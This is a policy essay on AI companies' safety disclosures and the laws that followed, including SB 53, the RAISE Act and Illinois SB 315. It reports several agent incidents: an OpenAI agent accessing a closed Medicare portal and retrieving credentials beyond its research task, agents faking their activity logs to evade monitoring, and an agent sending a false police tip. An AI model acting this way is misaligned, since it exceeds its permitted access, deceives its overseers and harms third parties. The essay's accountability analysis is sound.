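Google replied through the press that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It said that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, went through rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". A spokesperson then told TIME that Google had given the model to AISI and to the firms Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but that AISI had received it only after the release on 25 March. The company had not said this in five months of questions.

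That admission makes the definition of deployment important. At Bletchley in 2023, governments and companies agreed that tests for harmful capabilities should take place both before and after deployment. If Google deployed the model in March, the British government's testers saw it too late, but they may have had it in time if deployment came only with the production launch. Google's statement was true on either reading, but anyone who read it without the later detail would probably have assumed that AISI tested the model first.

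In its reply, Google did not answer the first two demands and met part of the third, for one model. It appeared to do better with its next major release, Gemini 3. When Google announced the model in November 2025, it said it had given AISI early access and obtained independent assessments from Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode. The letter may have contributed to this, but so may the press coverage or a less hurried release schedule.

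Neither TIME nor Nolan reported any comment from a minister. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025, according to press reports, the government had delayed its plans to regulate AI because it wanted to stay closer to the Trump administration's approach. Kyle moved to another department in a reshuffle a week after the letter.

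Ministers could have found out whether AISI had received the model without asking Google, because AISI is part of their own government. For months they could have answered the journalists who were asking the company. One plausible reason for their silence is that AISI depended on the companies' cooperation and might have lost access to the next model if ministers had publicly rebuked Google. If so, the British government put its own relationship with Google ahead of the public's interest. The signatories overlooked this possibility when they described governments and the public as common victims of a breach.

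### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into a part of a Services Australia website that was closed to the public. Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's universal public health insurance, and researchers used the site to look up total spending on treatments and medicines. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the break-in the first known case of an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to the Australian government's systems.

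The model was experimental and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products, and the company did not intend to release it. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, OpenAI said it had been training the model to find and analyse public information. The task that day was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria.

The agent accessed unpublished statistics and internal files, but OpenAI and the government both said it had not accessed anyone's medical records. Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since been published. The breach did little damage, and most of the later criticism was about how long OpenAI took to report it.

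After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI began reviewing old training runs and found the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November. It reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August and emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, Australian time. The email came 29 days after 12 August and 83 days after the breach by Australian dates (84 counting from the American date).

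OpenAI sent the email to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia found it almost 36 hours later, on the afternoon of Friday 11 September, during a daily check of the inbox. They began triaging it that day but did not start testing whether the flaw was real until Monday. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the government's main body for cyber attacks. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email arrived. The public learned of it on 24 September.

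The table divides up the 97 days between the breach and the prime minister's announcement, by Australian dates.

| Period | Days | What was happening | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Nobody had documented the breach | OpenAI, by monitoring its agents; Services Australia, by detecting the intruder |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI knew and had not told Australia | OpenAI |
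| 10 to 19 September | 9 | The notice was making its way to the prime minister's office | Services Australia; OpenAI, by alerting senior officials |
| 19 to 24 September | 5 | The prime minister's office knew and had not told the public | The government |

OpenAI's knowing silence therefore accounts for less than a third of the delay. It is still the hardest part to excuse, because the company knew of a flaw in a government website and didn't tell the owner for a month. Other intruders could have used the flaw in that time. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs, later said that attackers now exploit a newly detected flaw within about ten hours, compared with about two and a half years in the past.

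OpenAI also had at least one obvious chance to disclose the breach. *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI's Australia incident* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, met Marles on 1 September, nearly three weeks after the security team had documented the breach. Marles had gone to California to discuss working with AI companies on their most advanced models. On 14 September Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, met senior Australian officials. Neither executive seems to have mentioned the incident.

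The 1 September meeting is more damaging than the one on 14 September. OpenAI had sent its email by the second meeting, so O'Leary may have assumed that the officials knew, but nobody could have assumed that on 1 September. If Altman knew about the breach by then, he concealed it from a deputy prime minister who had come to talk about cooperation. If he didn't know, OpenAI's security staff had found an intrusion into a foreign government's systems and nobody had told the chief executive before he met that government's deputy prime minister. There is no public evidence of whether he knew.

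Hashim also criticises OpenAI for leaving the breach out of the incident reports it published on 16 September, when it said it would now favour disclosure even in doubtful cases. This complaint is weaker, because Services Australia had confirmed the flaw only the day before and publicity might have drawn attackers to it. According to the documents in Information Age, government staff were worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

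The content of the notice was also a problem. OpenAI wrote that its model had found a "security vulnerability" and offered to brief the agency's security team. An outside researcher would report a flaw the same way, and OpenAI had used the address meant for such reports. But unlike a researcher who only finds a flaw, OpenAI was reporting one that its own agent had already exploited, and an official skimming the inbox could easily have missed the difference. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) adds, citing the Guardian, that OpenAI had used AI to help write the email.

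The notice also seems to have been wrong about credentials, meaning passwords or keys that open other parts of a system. OpenAI told Services Australia in September that it had found no evidence of the model accessing any, but its later statement, carried by IT-Online, listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. Stolen credentials can let an intruder return, so an agency deciding how urgently to act would want to know about them.

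### How Australia responded

Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made the breach public while he was in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, just after speaking to Altman by telephone. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that he told journalists OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government and that the way it had done so was "unacceptable". He still knew little about what had happened. For example, he assumed that someone had commercial reasons for researching medicine prices, when the agent was doing a training exercise. OpenAI had given officials their first technical briefing only on 22 September.

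The Australian government set up a taskforce to carry out an "urgent and immediate review", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The Australian Signals Directorate, an electronic intelligence agency, helped with a forensic investigation. Albanese said the government would seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police. "There will obviously be legal consequences," he said. Officials were also to find out why Australia's security agencies had missed the intrusion.

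Ministers tried to reassure people about three other sites that OpenAI's agents had visited, belonging to a national health statistics body, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department. Marles said the visits appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. But five days later OpenAI said that the crime statistics site had returned internal logs and settings, and that agents had used an exposed access key to query a reporting system in Victoria. It said it was unclear how much of the Victorian material outsiders were meant to see.

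OpenAI apologised when it gave that account on 29 September. It said it should have handled its response better and announced its own Australian task force, separate from the government's, as The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports. It also paused some training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

A week later, on 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney to appear before a parliamentary committee on AI, where he began with another apology. The committee had wanted Altman, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that he declined to appear. Jo Briskey, the committee's chair and a member of the governing Labor Party, called the breach "utterly unacceptable".

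He also explained the delay, saying that OpenAI had "wanted to understand more of the facts" before it spoke to the people affected (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He now thought it was better to inform them at once, even with partial information. By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations around the world of similar incidents.

His explanation would be more convincing if the notice had been thorough, but after 29 days OpenAI sent a short email that apparently misstated one of the facts it had been waiting to establish. Services Australia also had records that might have helped OpenAI understand the incident sooner. And a company can warn someone about a security weakness before it knows the full extent of the incident.

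Kwon agreed with a suggestion that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not written. The company deserves credit for volunteering something it could probably have kept to itself. Kwon's answer is awkward for the government, which had no way of detecting such an intrusion and no law requiring anyone to report it. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could decide for themselves whether to tell victims, and that both said they would welcome a legal duty.

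On 10 November Albanese announced that the government had accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. The government plans to set up an AI safety regulator, make companies report incidents and consider new criminal offences, with legislation to follow in 2027. In a press release, he and three other ministers said "the disclosure was inadequate".

OpenAI did not face the legal consequences that Albanese had promised in September. The federal police told parliament that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Albanese now called the breach "minor" in its direct effects. When reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots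 AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The government was also selective about what it disclosed. It published the review's recommendations but withheld the findings, and Albanese cited national security as the reason. Services Australia helped carry out the review, although it had been slow itself. Marles said the report "makes clear" that Australia has very good cybersecurity protections, but nobody outside the government could check this. The documents showing how slowly the email had moved through the government came out two weeks later, after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them.

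### Other late disclosures in 2026

In a similar case, Google's models hacked three other companies in May 2026. Google found out in July but, according to Hashim, said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal reported the hacks in mid-September. In that respect, Google did worse than OpenAI, which told Australia about its agent before any journalist did. Google's case still caused much less political trouble at the time. Hashim, writing a week after the Journal's report, mentions the hacks in one sentence and records no government response.

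American politicians took more interest in the attack on Hugging Face. On 9 September Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Altman that "new, disturbing evidence" had led the subcommittee to examine OpenAI's handling of the attack. According to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026), he accused OpenAI of having "redacted many important details" and of recklessly continuing its tests after detecting rogue behaviour. He asked 16 questions and demanded answers and internal records by 1 October.

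Hawley complained more about an incomplete disclosure than a late one. His letter also carried more force than the British parliamentarians' letter because Senate committees can subpoena documents and witnesses. Two members of the House of Representatives had earlier asked OpenAI about similar cases and said it refused to answer. OpenAI responded to Hawley's inquiry by calling for mandatory national safety rules, including rules on reporting incidents.

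Hawley's letter had the same date, in US time, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia. Reuters had revealed the German wiki incident five days earlier. OpenAI may have sent the email because it feared exposure, but the timing fits equally well with a slow internal review that happened to end that week.

British politicians returned to the subject in October 2026, when the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade questioned executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that the hearing was about the safety of the companies' agents in general. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said the company had scrapped the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because "it hadn't progressed enough with alignment". Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic called his company's safety processes rigorous but accepted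 that models might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

Giving up a finished model is costly, so Duff Gordon's example is fair evidence that OpenAI will sometimes put safety ahead of sales. But it is weak evidence that the company is candid. A company can be careful about what it releases and still be slow to admit what its unreleased models have done, and the Australian breach involved an unreleased model.

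### Why the responses differed

The table ranks the cases from the weakest official response to the strongest.

| Case | Official response | Victim | Had the company promised to disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's hacks of May 2026 | None reported in the first week | Three private companies | No |
| Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | A letter from 63 parliamentarians; no reported comment from ministers | No identifiable victim | Yes, without a deadline |
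| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | A Senate subcommittee's inquiry; questions from two members of the House | A private company | No |
| OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal | A complaint from the prime minister, a taskforce, a forensic investigation, a parliamentary hearing and planned legislation | A government agency | No |

Whether a company had made a promise evidently did not determine how a government reacted. Google had promised three times to publish the kind of report it delayed, and ministers took no action. OpenAI had made no public promise to notify Australia, yet it faced the strongest response of the four.

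The presence of a victim partly explains the pattern, since a victim can complain and a reporter can describe the harm. The late Gemini report left people without information, but few would have noticed. However, Google's hacks had three victims and drew less attention than the attack on Hugging Face, which had one. Hacked companies may also prefer to keep quiet, because publicity could worry their customers.

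The government's ownership of the system probably mattered more. When an agent enters a government's computers, ministers have to answer for the weakness that let it in, and one way to do that is to blame the late disclosure. Governments also have the staff, records and legal standing to investigate. Medicare's involvement made the matter even more sensitive. The Straits Times calls Medicare a prized and trusted institution, and many Australians would have heard "Medicare hack" and thought of their own medical records before learning that the agent had seen only statistics.

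A clearly dated delay was not enough to prompt a government to respond. Anyone could measure Google's delay as easily as OpenAI's. In early 2025, OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took to publish its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but no parliamentarians wrote to OpenAI. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had singled out Google partly because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

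In Australia, the delay mainly affected what the government complained about. Albanese would have had to respond to the breach even if OpenAI had reported it in August, because it was the first of its kind. But he considered the damage minor, so he could hardly have complained much about that. He could complain about the 29 days of silence and the badly addressed email, which voters could understand without knowing anything about AI.

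Politics also made Australia more ready to act than Britain had been. Albanese's government had created an Office of AI in July 2026 and was already drafting national standards. Three days before he announced the breach, Australia had joined more than 20 other countries in calling for control of frontier models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* reports that the government used the incident to strengthen its case. In a JWS Research survey that August, 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity. The government had also been arguing with OpenAI and Anthropic about copyright.

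Britain's desire for investment does not fully explain its silence, since Australia wanted investment too, and both Albanese and Marles had visited California that month to meet technology leaders. The timing may matter as much as the country. In August 2025, a late model card interested mainly specialists. By the autumn of 2026, a series of rogue agents had been in the news for months, and British MPs were questioning Google DeepMind in person.

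Four cases are too few to tell these explanations apart, especially since only one involved a government's own systems. The more than 100 organisations that OpenAI has notified would make a better test. If governments responded more strongly when the affected organisation was a public body than when it was a private company that had waited just as long to be notified, the most likely cause would be who owned the systems.

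The pattern also affects what companies choose to disclose. Suppose a company finds an incident that the victim has not noticed. If it reports the incident late, it suffers harm L from anger and bad publicity. If it keeps quiet, it suffers no harm unless the truth comes out, which happens with probability q and causes harm S. A purely selfish company reports the incident only if L is no more than q·S. If q is one in ten, such a company reports only if being found out would be at least ten times as harmful as reporting late.

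Kwon's testimony suggests that q was low in the Medicare case. Yet OpenAI, which owned up, fared much worse in Australia that autumn than Google did over hacks that a newspaper uncovered. The two cases differ in other ways, but a company comparing them could conclude that silence is safer. The Australian review seems to address this danger. It recommends exploring legal protection for developers that promptly report incidents and near misses, which would lower L for those who come forward early.

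## Do broken promises lead to binding law?

Broken promises have seldom been the main reason for AI laws. In 2025 and 2026, three American states made some of the companies' voluntary disclosures mandatory, but their lawmakers complained mainly about uneven reporting and federal inaction. Incidents in which AI agents broke into other people's systems have since done more than broken promises to prompt calls for stricter rules, though the US federal government responded to them with another voluntary agreement rather than a law.

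### The disclosures that are now legal duties

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and sets its strictest requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework. By the day they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish, in a model card or elsewhere, a summary of its catastrophic risks, the results of their assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

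Unlike the Seoul commitments of 2024, SB 53 sets a deadline for the report and defines deployment. A company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Google might have claimed that exception for its "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it would have struggled to show that it was offering the model to hundreds of millions of people mainly to evaluate it.

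The rules on incidents are narrower. A developer has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger. Three of the four kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. Catastrophic harm means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The reports are confidential, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymised annual summaries.

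SB 53 does not require a company to tell the victim of an incident. An agent copying files from a government website, as OpenAI's did in Australia, would probably fall below the law's reporting threshold. Even if it met the threshold, the report would go to California's government, not Australia's.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026. They brought the Act into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can add reporting requirements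 without a new statute.

Illinois added an outside check with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor examines the company's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, though the company can require them to stay on its premises and restrict note-taking. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

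Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes SB 315 as a move from transparency to verification, in which an independent party checks that a company has done what it says. SB 315 goes further than the White House Accord of September 2026, whose auditors report only to a committee of the company's board. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, who does not have to judge whether the company's framework is strict enough.

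Under the European Union's AI Act, the main duties of developers whose models pose systemic risks are to evaluate the models, test them against attack, secure them and report serious incidents, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Those duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. A code of practice published in July 2025 fills in the details. Companies that sign it agree to give the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and to report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

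Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. The code gives the public less information than California's SB 53 does, because signatories have to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk. The European Commission has more access than the public, and since August 2026 it has had the power to demand information, evaluate a model itself and restrict its sale.

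| Law | What the public must get | What the authorities must get | Maximum penalty | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework; a risk summary by the day of deployment | Critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; regular summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, but critical incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
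| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California, plus a redacted audit report each year | As in New York, plus the redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Summaries where they help to assess or reduce systemic risk | Serious incidents "without undue delay" under the Act, or within 2 to 15 days under the code; a framework and model reports under the code | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

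A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion faces a maximum penalty of $300 million in Europe, but at most $1 million per violation in California, or 0.01 per cent of its revenue.

### How a company's own framework becomes binding

All three state laws require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The company decides what to promise, but the words "comply with" make that promise a legal duty, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the company breaks it. A second rule forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether the company is complying.

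Enforcing a company's own framework spares legislators from having to define what makes a model safe. If SB 53 had been in force in August 2025, xAI could have faced a penalty for releasing Grok Code Fast 1 above its own limit on dishonesty. The state would have had to show only that the limit was part of xAI's framework and that no exception applied, not that the limit was sensible.

SB 53 also lets a company change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic openly dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026 and gave reasons, so SB 53 probably allowed the change. The Future of Life Institute has since urged the company to reverse it, but California's attorney general has no power under SB 53 to require that.

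In Ayres and Braithwaite's model of enforced self-regulation, the state approves each firm's rules before enforcing them. The American states enforce companies' rules without approving them first. This gives companies a reason to promise less, because a firm can be fined for breaking a numerical limit it set itself, but it can hardly breach a statement that it "may consider" further safeguards.

Enforcement also depends on someone noticing the breach. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way of checking compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 does make whistleblowing safer. Developers may not punish staff responsible for handling critical safety risks who report a violation to the attorney general, and large developers must give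 these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections should make detection more likely, but only for breaches that the staff recognise.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI said in the system card that this was the first model it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity under its framework, and that it was "activating the associated safeguards".

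The Midas Project alleged that some of those safeguards were missing. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, explains that OpenAI's framework calls for protections against people misusing a model for hacking, and for protections against the model itself acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project could find no sign that OpenAI had put the second kind in place before release.

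OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra protections were necessary only when a high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report released with the model. Based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

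Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, replied that he did not find the documents ambiguous. The California Legislature lists Encode among the sponsors of SB 53, so Encode is not neutral. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. It also doubted the claim about autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already ranked first in the world on tests of independent work.

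OpenAI's reply works only if both the framework's wording and the facts support it. OpenAI wrote the framework, so it is uncomfortable for the company to benefit from unclear wording. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 doesn't require them to treat frameworks the same way. If the explanation in the safety report changed the framework, OpenAI was allowed to make that change but had to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days.

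OpenAI treated uncertainty in two different ways. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold for hacking, and applied the safeguards because it could not rule this out. It also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, but in that case it relied on indirect tests and did not apply the safeguards. A cautious company could defend either approach, but it is hard to see a reason to use both for the same model.

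Good faith might not protect OpenAI if its reading is wrong. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. An honest mistake would probably mainly affect the size of the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there appears to have been no public decision since. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* lists the case under "Evading the rules", as part of what the group considers a pattern of companies not keeping commitments that conflict with a release. Until a court or the attorney general rules on the case, companies will not know whether an unclear framework reduces their legal risk or adds to it.

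### Why the states legislated

Legislators in California came closest to blaming the companies in the findings at the start of SB 53, which set out their reasons for the bill. They wrote that the major developers had made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient", and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory. The findings do not mention a broken promise or name a company.

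New York's legislators used almost the same words, as did the drafters of an Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. Governor JB Pritzker signed a different Illinois bill, which has no legislative findings. The repeated sentence is better evidence that states copied California than that three legislatures independently lost patience with the industry.

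A complaint about uneven reporting applies both to companies that broke their Seoul commitments, such as Mistral, and to companies that never signed them, such as DeepSeek. Legislators may have wanted to bind the companies that never signed as much as those that broke their commitments.

The timing is also evidence against broken promises as the original cause. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee traces SB 53 to SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener, that was meant to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, months before the Seoul deadline for frameworks and before Google's late report on Gemini. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 put their June 2025 report into effect. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the White House commitments.

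Governors gave federal inaction as another reason for binding law. Andrews reports that Hochul said New York was acting "as the federal government lags behind", and that pressure from the technology industry had weakened the bill. Pritzker complains in WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass such a law. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel. The Daily Herald quotes him saying that governments had built safeguards for each "so everyday people can trust that these technologies are safe".

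Companies that kept their promises probably contributed to these laws too. They had shown that a developer could write a framework, publish test results and stay in business, which made it harder to call the same duties unworkable. Much of what SB 53 requires in a framework, such as risk thresholds, safeguards and a role for outsiders, was already in the Seoul commitments. Legislators could use the voluntary promises as a draft, and had a reason to make them compulsory because some companies had ignored them.

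### What the incidents of 2026 changed

All three state laws came before the public learned about rogue agents. Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, and OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face later that month. The attack exposed a weakness in California's SB 53, which was already in force. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

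The official's reading is plausible, because nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. The best argument against it is that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which sounds like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. But the incident counts only if the deception also shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the statute includes no way to measure that risk. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

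Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the attack. He had an interest in saying so, as the bill's author and a candidate for Congress, but he had been arguing for such rules for at least two years. The bill would also have required annual audits and a way to shut a model down, though nobody can know whether auditors would have found the flaw in OpenAI's test environment.

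State officials nevertheless treated the attack as a reason to act. In a 4 August letter to OpenAI, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), a group of attorneys general faulted the company for failing to confirm that its test environment was actually isolated. In September a bipartisan group asked Congress to regulate large AI developers immediately. Newsom ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents and signed two bills to strengthen safeguards, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports.

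On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He alleges in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the company "misled and endangered the public" by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the suit claims public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. Both are general legal grounds that long predate SB 53. If Bonta wins, companies could face legal consequences for what they tell the public about safety, even where no AI statute applies.

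J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (2026) that the attack showed the "inherent limitations" of voluntary risk management. An accident alone doesn't prove this, since companies under strict legal duties have accidents too, but Branch also bases the argument on OpenAI's deliberate decision to run the test without some of its safeguards. A legal rule can't prevent every software flaw, but it can stop a company from making that kind of decision on its own.

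### The federal government's answer

Incidents do not reliably lead to binding law. The US federal government had reason to legislate early, because its own websites were among those that OpenAI's agents had interacted with in unexpected ways. President Trump instead invited the companies to lunch and signed the voluntary Accord with them. "I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," he told reporters afterwards, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL.

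Trump's administration had already moved away from binding rules. On the first day of his second term he repealed President Biden's executive order on AI, and his administration later cancelled requirements for developers to share safety tests with the government. In December 2025 he signed an order aimed at blocking state AI laws, arguing that a patchwork of rules could stifle the industry. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) cites three federal attempts to prevent states from regulating AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress could override one, and SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law overrides it.

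The administration has put some pressure on AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, said after the lunch that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. When Anthropic disclosed in October that its agents had sent a false tip about a murder to a police website in Philadelphia, the White House said that notifying those affected was "not optional". Yet the Accord doesn't require companies to notify anyone, so the government still left them to decide whether to disclose.

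### Australia and Britain

Australia is the clearest case of an incident changing a government's plans. In July 2026, before ministers knew about the Medicare breach, the Australian Government announced in *AI in Australia's interests* (2026) that it would legislate national AI standards early in 2027. Most of the standards concerned data centres, which would have to pay for their own power supply and use water efficiently. The government also promised to protect artists' work, and left its consumer safety priorities until later.

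After the breach, Australia added the regulator, compulsory incident reports and possible criminal offences that Albanese announced in November. Australia already had an AI Safety Institute and might have adopted these measures eventually, but the breach brought them forward. OpenAI had not promised to report such incidents to Australia, so a broken promise cannot explain the change.

In Britain, there was a broken promise but no incident. Sixty-three parliamentarians accused Google of a breach of trust in August 2025, and no law followed. The governing Labour Party had promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government delayed its plans early in 2025 and does not appear to have introduced a bill since. Ministers who criticised a company for a late disclosure would have to explain their own longer delay.

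### The case for and against binding rules

Sarah Myers West, who advised the Federal Trade Commission and now co-directs the AI Now Institute, thinks the voluntary approach has been tried long enough. She told the Associated Press that it had "consistently" failed to make companies police their own conduct or obey existing law. She added that the Accord lacks the specific guidelines on testing and reporting that were in the 2023 commitments. "Consistently" is a little too strong, since Wang and colleagues found public evidence for about half of those commitments. But companies did worst on the most demanding promises, which are the ones a government would most want to write into law.

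David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, called the Accord "no substitute for hard law". He was concerned about speed, because companies now release new generations of models within weeks of each other. That pace is a good reason to doubt that competing companies will stop to check their work, but it also makes it hard for legislators to keep up. New York's law takes effect more than a year after Hochul signed it. The first major incident happened within seven months of SB 53 coming into force, and the law did not cover it.

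The strongest argument for voluntary rules is that companies can change a promise in a day, while a legislature that guesses wrongly about the next danger may take years to correct its law. SB 53 partly avoids this problem by binding companies to frameworks that they can update, and the state must review the law's main definitions every year from 2027. A promise that is quick to make can still leave the details for later, as the Accord did.

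Trump also argues that free development is the key to beating China, and has warned voters not to "kill the Golden Goose". Investors at a technology event in San Francisco in October agreed, and said that the government's approach would bring higher profits to companies building AI for defence and security. Higher profits may help America to compete, but they are not evidence that the public is safe. There is also little sign that light regulation drives investors away. The Los Angeles Times reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, the year SB 53 took effect. A much stricter law might have had a different effect.

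Some companies now ask for binding rules. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it called on California to strengthen the law (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). It has also proposed federal rules that include third-party audits. According to a critique published by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the proposal presents its duties as a list when they really form a sequence, and its most important parts depend on steps OpenAI left out. Auditors, for example, need an agreed standard before they can tell whether a company has met it.

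A careful company has an honest reason to want such a law, because it would make free-riding rivals pay for safety tests too. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI also needed to repair its reputation. One expert told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's request might both help prevent a catastrophe and protect the company's lead by hindering competitors.

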